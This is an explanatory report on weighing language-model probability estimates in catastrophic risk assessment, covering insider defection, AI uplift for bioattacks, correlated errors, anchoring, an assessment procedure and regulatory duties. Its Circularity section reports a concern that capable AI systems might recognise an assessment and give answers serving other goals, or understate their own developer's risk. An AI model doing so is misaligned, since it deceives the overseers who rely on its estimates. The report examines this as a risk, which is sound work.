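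Experts can therefore err in both directions, expecting progress that is too slow on test scores and too fast on practical help. Learning the result changed their estimates of the danger only a little. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their forecast of an epidemic, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. In the first survey, the middle half of the forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference that can't be seen from the median alone.

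An assessor can't derive a defection rate directly from the 0.3%, because Parry and colleagues count accidental releases as human-caused. Suppose that half of the risk comes from deliberate attacks, and that all the attackers belong to a group of 150,000 specialists. If one attempt in ten causes such an epidemic, the implied rate is 0.1 attempts per million specialists per year. If one in a hundred does, the rate is 1 per million. The one-half share and both success rates are invented, but they are about as defensible as any other guess.

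The trial also did not measure whether people want to cause harm, which is the main uncertainty about a professional who already has the skills. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) briefly argues that the risk has been low because only a few hundred people come from the top virology programmes and they have not been inclined to start a pandemic. If AI gives hundreds of millions of people the same skills, it argues, the risk grows by orders of magnitude.

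The size of the population matters, but a few hundred people provide very little evidence about intent. If 300 virologists worked for 30 years without an attack, the rule of three applied to those 9,000 person-years would exclude only rates above about 1 in 3,000 per person per year. That limit is over 1,000 times Righetti's estimate for biologists with doctorates. Newly capable people may also be less likely to try. In Righetti's scenario with the AI coach, the number of people able to produce a virus and attack with it rises elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because most of the newcomers belong to groups with a lower assumed rate of trying.

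## How to use a model's number in a risk assessment

An assessor who has a rough base rate and a model's probability must decide how much weight to give the model. Specialists disagree about this, partly because they have different decisions in mind.

### Three views

Lorenz and Fritz make the best case for letting language models stand in for experts. Most organizations do without quantitative risk assessment because they can't pay for a human panel, and in fast-moving fields the answers would come too late. Without a model's estimate, they would often have none. An LLM panel can also repeat the work whenever the evidence changes, which human panels rarely have the budget to do. But an estimate is only worth having if it is informative, and nobody has shown that models' estimates are informative for rare events such as defection.

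A more cautious view is that language models should help with everything except the final number. They could rank factors by importance, look for gaps and give experts something to argue with. Jackson and colleagues point out that building a risk model is useful even before it contains any numbers, because it forces people to state their assumptions and shows where evidence is missing. An expert can judge an overlooked factor suggested by a language model on its merits, even if the language model's probabilities are worthless. The main danger is that experts may stop looking for other factors once they have a long and plausible list.

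Others would keep model estimates out of decisions about rare catastrophes. When a probability is near one in a million, an estimate can be wrong by a factor of 100 without anyone noticing for decades. The number also makes a guess look like a measurement, and anyone who dislikes it can reword the prompt until the model gives one they prefer. These are strong reasons not to base such a decision on a model's number alone, but weaker reasons to use no numbers, because the decision would still rest on rough probabilities. Tetlock and colleagues made this point in reply to a similar objection.

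### How errors combine

Risk models usually multiply several factors, so an assessor needs to know how errors in the factors affect the product. Suppose there are five factors, each with a 90% interval that runs from a third of the estimate to three times it. On a logarithmic scale, each interval extends ln 3, or about 1.10, on either side of the estimate.

If the errors are independent, some estimates will be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. The product's interval then extends √5 × 1.10 = 2.46 in either direction, a factor of about 12. If the errors are perfectly correlated, they don't cancel, and the interval extends 5 × 1.10 = 5.49 in either direction, a factor of 3<sup>5</sup> = 243.

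In between, if any two errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the product is uncertain by this factor:

3<sup>√(5 + 20*ρ*)</sup>

| Correlation between errors | Product uncertain by a factor of | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 27 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 28 |
| 1 | 243 | 264 |

Even a correlation of 0.2 more than doubles the factor. The last column shows how far the mean can exceed the median, assuming that the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale. High values pull up the mean because, if the median is one death a year, a value 12 times lower is less than one death below it, while a value 12 times higher is 11 deaths above it. When all the errors move together, the mean lies above the top of the 90% interval, so it depends mostly on values that have less than a 5% chance of being right. In practice the mean would be somewhat lower, because no probability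 can exceed 1 and no attack can kill more than the world's population.

Expected harm is a mean, so an assessor who reports only the median could understate it severely. But the mean depends heavily on assumptions about the extremes of the distribution, where there is the least evidence. Reporting both the mean and the median is safer.

Many risk models combine their factors by simulation, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* does. The computer draws a random value for each factor, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. If it draws each value separately, the simulation treats the errors in the factors as independent. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume independence and that this is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at the others too.

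Estimating the correlations is hard because an assessor would need evidence about each pair of factors, and five factors have ten pairs while ten factors have 45. This is a practical reason to keep a risk model small. Instead of estimating the correlations, an assessor can quickly run the simulation twice, once with independent draws and once with all the factors moving together, and report both results.

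### Why one model's errors move together

Estimates from a single language model are likely to be wrong in the same direction because they share the same training and tendencies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. All three overestimated the probability of "Yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. This kind of bias compounds when a risk model multiplies probabilities. If five steps each have a true probability of 30% and the language model's estimate is 40% for each, the product is more than four times too high.

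Switching to another developer's model may not help much. Spiro found that errors had an average correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. Three models with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, by the formula for the effective size of a panel.

The 0.77 correlation between models' errors probably overstates how similar the models' reasoning is. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, and both models face the same outcome, which raises the correlation. If two forecasters knew nothing and answered 30% every time, their errors would have a correlation of 1. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but these come from other research, so the comparison may not be exact. The models were also older and had no web search. Still, an assessor should treat agreement among three models as slightly more than one independent forecast,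 and much less than three.

### Ranking safeguards and testing thresholds

Only some decisions can tolerate these errors. In a risk model that multiplies its factors, a safeguard that halves any one factor halves the total risk, whatever the other values are. To compare it with a safeguard that cuts a factor by a fifth, an assessor only needs to know those two fractions. The total could be wrong by a factor of 243 without changing the ranking.

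The ranking is less reliable if the safeguards act on different sources of risk. Suppose a model attributes 80% of a laboratory's risk to insiders and 20% to outsiders. Better background checks would remove a quarter of the insider risk, or 20% of the total, and stronger locks would remove half of the outsider risk, or 10% of the total. If the model overestimated both sources tenfold, the checks would still remove more risk. But if it overestimated only the insider risk, by more than a factor of two, the locks would remove more.

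Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement on a ranking can matter more than agreement on absolute numbers. Two risk models may give very different figures for annual damage and still rank three safeguards in the same order. That agreement is reassuring if the risk models differ in structure and evidence, but much less so if one language model supplied the numbers for both.

Comparing a risk to a fixed limit requires an estimate of its absolute size. US aviation rules, for example, require that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. For limits like this, Jackson and colleagues suggest conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates. However, most risk models cover only some of the ways harm could happen, so they tend to underestimate the total risk. Their estimates may show that a risk is over the limit, but they can't show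 that it is under.

### One decision that holds and one that flips

For the invented workforce of 10,000 people, which had one recorded case in 30 years, the plausible rate of defection was 0.08 to 19 per million people per year, with a central estimate of about 3.3. Suppose each case causes $100 million of harm and the employer is considering two measures. A confidential hotline for reporting concerns costs $10,000 a year and would prevent a quarter of cases. Yearly vetting of all staff costs $1 million and would prevent half.

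| | Low end | Central estimate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate per million people per year | 0.08 | 3.3 | 19 |
| Expected cases per year | 0.0008 | 0.033 | 0.19 |
| Yearly benefit of the hotline | $20,000 | $825,000 | $4.75 million |
| Yearly benefit of vetting | $40,000 | $1.65 million | $9.5 million |

The hotline is worth its cost even if the rate is at the low end, so the employer can set it up without asking a model for a better estimate.

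Vetting would lose $960,000 a year at the low end of the range and gain $8.5 million at the high end. It breaks even at 2 defections per million people per year, well inside the range. A model's estimate of 1 per million would favor not vetting, and an estimate of 4 would favor vetting, but neither is reliable enough to settle the decision. The employer would do better to look for more evidence, or to vet only the few hundred people with the most dangerous access. It could also decide openly which mistake it would rather make.

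A legal limit would cause the same problem. If a regulator allowed at most a 1% yearly chance of a case, the employer could not show that it complied, because the chance could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 17%.

Calculating the break-even rate before asking anyone for a probability helps, because it is easier to judge whether the rate is above or below 2 per million than to estimate the rate itself. The harm per case also needs a break-even calculation. If a case cost only $10 million, the hotline's benefit at the low end would drop to $2,000, and that decision would also reverse.

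### How people respond to a model's forecast

Once experts have seen a model's number, their own estimates are no longer independent of it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made numerical estimates alone and then with an AI recommendation. On average, they moved about halfway to the AI's figure, whether or not this made their estimates more accurate. The effect was stronger under time pressure, in line with earlier research that *Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes.

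People may not defer to AI much more than to other advisers. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) measured how much weight participants gave to advice when they revised their forecasts. The average weight was 0.65 for a company's AI system and 0.55 for both a personal AI and a human expert, but the confidence intervals overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance. When participants saw recommendations from both AI systems, they kept only about a third of the weight on their own first forecast.

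It is often sensible for an expert to move halfway towards a model's estimate, since the average of two equally good forecasts is usually more accurate than either one. But if the assessor then averages the expert's revised estimate with the model's, the model gets three-quarters of the weight, because half of the revised estimate already came from the model.

Adjusting a very small probability toward a model's number can greatly increase it. If an expert puts the yearly chance of defection at 1 in a million and moves halfway to a model's 0.5%, the new estimate is 0.25%, about 2,500 times the original. Moving halfway on a logarithmic scale still raises the estimate about 70-fold.

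*Confirmation bias* (2025) found that participants moved their guesses towards a language model's, but found no evidence that they became more accurate overall. When the model was wrong, participants who also saw arguments did better than those who saw only its guess. This result came from an exploratory analysis, so it is only weak evidence that sharing a model's reasons is safer than sharing its number alone.

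A number also seems to pull people's estimates towards it more strongly when they see it before the background information. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) tested both orders. When people saw the number first, their estimates were on average 51% as far from it as the true value was, compared with 68% when they saw it afterwards. The result is plausible but needs confirmation, because the reported effect size is 0.52 standard deviations, while the reported averages imply about 0.8.

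Experts can also make the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of combining human and AI judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting false headlines. In the first, which is the usual method, a person sees the AI's answer and then decides. In the second, a person and the AI answer separately, and another person breaks the tie if they disagree. The second method was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points when the data were pooled. When a correct AI answer contradicted a person's own, people who saw it adopted it only 34% of the time, while tiebreakers sided with a correct AI 71% of the time.

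The advantage of separate answers depends on the AI usually being right, as it was in 77% of cases. Separate answers gained 10.4 points when the AI was right and lost 11.9 when it was wrong, so by these averages the AI must be right at least 53% of the time for the method to help. Nobody can check whether an AI is right that often about defection. These tasks also had yes-or-no answers, and a tiebreaker can't settle whether a rate is 1 or 4 per million. Having people and models answer separately is still worthwhile, because it takes little effort and shows the assessor where they really disagree.

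There is little sign so far that models have distorted the forecasts of skilled crowds. Spiro examined 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and detected no shift towards what models would have predicted. But the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Spiro estimated, and Metaculus users are better at forecasting than most people who might consult a chatbot.

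### A procedure

An assessor who uses a model's number can follow these steps to limit the damage if the number is bad. The order of the steps matters, especially for the first few.

1. Define the event, including the population, the period and what counts as an attempt. Different definitions of defection can give answers that differ by a factor of millions, and no later step can repair that.
2. Find a base rate before asking a model. Someone who has already seen an answer may choose the comparison group that supports it. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes a prompt that puts the model through the same order, starting from a base rate and then adjusting for the case.
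3. Ask experts to write down their estimates and reasons before they see the model's number. They can look at its arguments afterwards and revise, as long as the assessor keeps both versions. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes showing human panelists a model's predictions and reasons, which is reasonable at this later stage.
4. Query models from several developers, with several wordings and answer formats, each in a new conversation. The variation shows how much of the answer depends on the tool. The prompts should leave out the experts' figures, since Tiwari and colleagues found that a model adds less when it has seen an existing forecast.
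5. Keep the spread of the first-round answers. Panels of models converge after feedback even when they learn nothing new. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* ran 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini and repeated the question until the standard deviation of their answers fell below 10%. Under such a rule, final agreement mostly reflects when the rounds stopped, so it is weak evidence that the answer is right.
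6. Check the separate answers for contradictions, since each one exposes an error. Asking for everything at once is not a dependable cure, since *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) found that collecting several estimates does not remove bias across the board.
7. Report a range, with the mean and the median. A model's own range is usually too narrow, so the assessor should start from the base-rate interval and narrow it only for a reason that can be stated.
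8. Record the model's version, the date, the settings, the full prompts and the evidence supplied. Developers change and withdraw models, and without a record nobody can tell whether a new answer reflects new evidence or a new model.
9. Move each factor across its range and see whether the decision changes. If it doesn't, more precision is a waste of effort. If it does, that factor deserves the experts' time.

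After running these checks, the assessor can use one continuous conversation to get the consistent set of numbers that a risk model needs. Lorenz and Fritz note that this sacrifices independence, because each answer then depends on the ones before it.

The assessor can also use the record to decide when to repeat the work. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop favoured updating a risk model when something important changes, as well as on fixed dates. Triggers could include a much more capable AI system, a new kind of attack or evidence that contradicts an assumption. For defection, a change in background checks would be a trigger.

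### Circularity

Jackson and colleagues raise several objections to simulated experts in their workshop paper. One is that using a language model to estimate the danger from AI is circular, because the model is itself the kind of system being assessed. A mistaken belief about what AI can do could affect both the model's behaviour and its estimate of the risk. They also worry that more capable systems may recognize that they are part of a risk assessment and give answers that serve other goals.

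The circularity hardly matters when estimating how often laboratory staff defected before modern AI, because that rate is a fact about people. It matters much more for uplift, where a developer might use its own model to estimate how much that model helps attackers. An assessor can partly guard against this by using models from other developers and checking whether each gives unusually low risk estimates for its own developer's products. This check would reveal a bias specific to one developer, but not one that all the models share.

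Jackson and colleagues don't think circularity justifies excluding model estimates entirely, because few experts know both AI and a particular danger. They recommend combining the estimates with human oversight and other methods. This is a fair compromise if the people involved form their own views before seeing the model's numbers, since a reviewer who only approves those numbers adds little independent judgment.

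### Missing validation

Nobody can check these estimates against outcomes, because the catastrophes they describe have not happened. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but an assessor of AI-assisted attacks has no equivalent records. Waiting for enough cases would defeat the purpose of the assessment, which is to prevent them.

The workshop participants proposed two partial substitutes. One is to test whether a risk model's conclusions are stable, for example whether the same factors rank as most important when different people supply the numbers. Stability limits the damage from a single bad input, but a stable model can still be wrong. The other is to test individual parts of the model. For example, before researchers run a trial of how much AI helps novices, the assessor can record the risk model's prediction and later compare it with the result.

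The laboratory trial with novices was a test of this kind. It showed that the forecasters had overestimated AI's help, and nobody had to wait for an attack to find out. No trial can check an estimate of the rate of defection in this way.

### Legitimacy

Policymakers may reject a model's estimate even if it is as accurate as an expert's. Jackson and colleagues observe that human experts have an institutional standing that automated systems lack. That standing is partly habit, but there are also good reasons for it, since an official can question an expert in a hearing, ask about conflicts of interest and hold the expert responsible for careless work. Berger and colleagues note that a human expert can be legally and ethically accountable in a way an algorithm can't.

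A named person should take responsibility for the final estimate and be able to give reasons for it beyond the fact that the model produced it. Publishing the prompts and the range of answers would let critics repeat the work, which they can't do with an expert's private judgment. Some details may have to stay confidential because they would help attackers, and the workshop participants suggested giving different readers different levels of access.

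The participants also wanted the people who check a risk model to be independent of those who build it. They warned against letting one organization sell services to an AI developer and later audit the same developer. A language model can't provide this independence, especially if it comes from the company under review.

### The Reactor Safety Study of 1975

Advocates of numerical risk models often cite nuclear power. Before the 1970s, regulators mostly argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst reactor accident. Once experts recognized that a molten core could breach the barriers, regulators had to argue that such an accident was very unlikely, which required estimating its probability.

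According to Jackson and colleagues, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate catastrophic failures in a complex engineered system. A fault tree starts from the accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from one failure, such as a broken pipe, and traces what happens as each safety system works or fails. Analysts could then estimate the probability of each small event and use those estimates to calculate the probability of the accident.

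Critics attacked the study's numbers, and in 1979 the commission partly withdrew its support. That year's accident at Three Mile Island developed from a series of seemingly minor faults instead of one dramatic break, the kind of path the study had identified as important. The study was useful for finding where the danger lay, even though its overall probabilities were disputed. Regulators later built on its methods and set numerical safety goals.

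This history supports using rough numbers to rank factors and expose assumptions, but it is a poor reason to trust a language model's estimate of defection. Engineers can test pumps and valves thousands of times and record how often they fail, and these parts don't try to get around the safety system. Jackson and colleagues add that traditional methods assume analysts can list most of the ways a system might fail, which is doubtful for AI systems that people use for almost anything. The nuclear industry also improved its estimates with decades of operating records. People who assess defection may improve their definitions and reporting, but they will still have too few cases to learn in the same way.

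### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI applies to developers of the most advanced models, who have extra duties under the EU's AI Act. Jackson and colleagues report that the code calls for companies that sign it to describe how harm could occur (risk modelling) and estimate how likely and severe it would be (risk estimation). These risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and harmful manipulation.

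The Code calls for "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what they are. A developer could therefore argue that an LLM panel qualifies, even if critics object that the method is unvalidated. California's SB 53 is similarly vague about probability. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, the law covers risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. This specifies the size of the harm, but "plausibly" gives an assessor no numerical threshold to compare with 0.5%.

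Under the Code, an AI developer estimating how much its model helps a defector has to justify its methods to a regulator. The Code's duties don't apply to a laboratory that employs scientists, so the laboratory can choose its own methods when assessing its staff. For now, a regulator can examine a developer's estimate if the developer reports its prompts, its range and the evidence for each factor, but not if it reports only a single percentage from a model.
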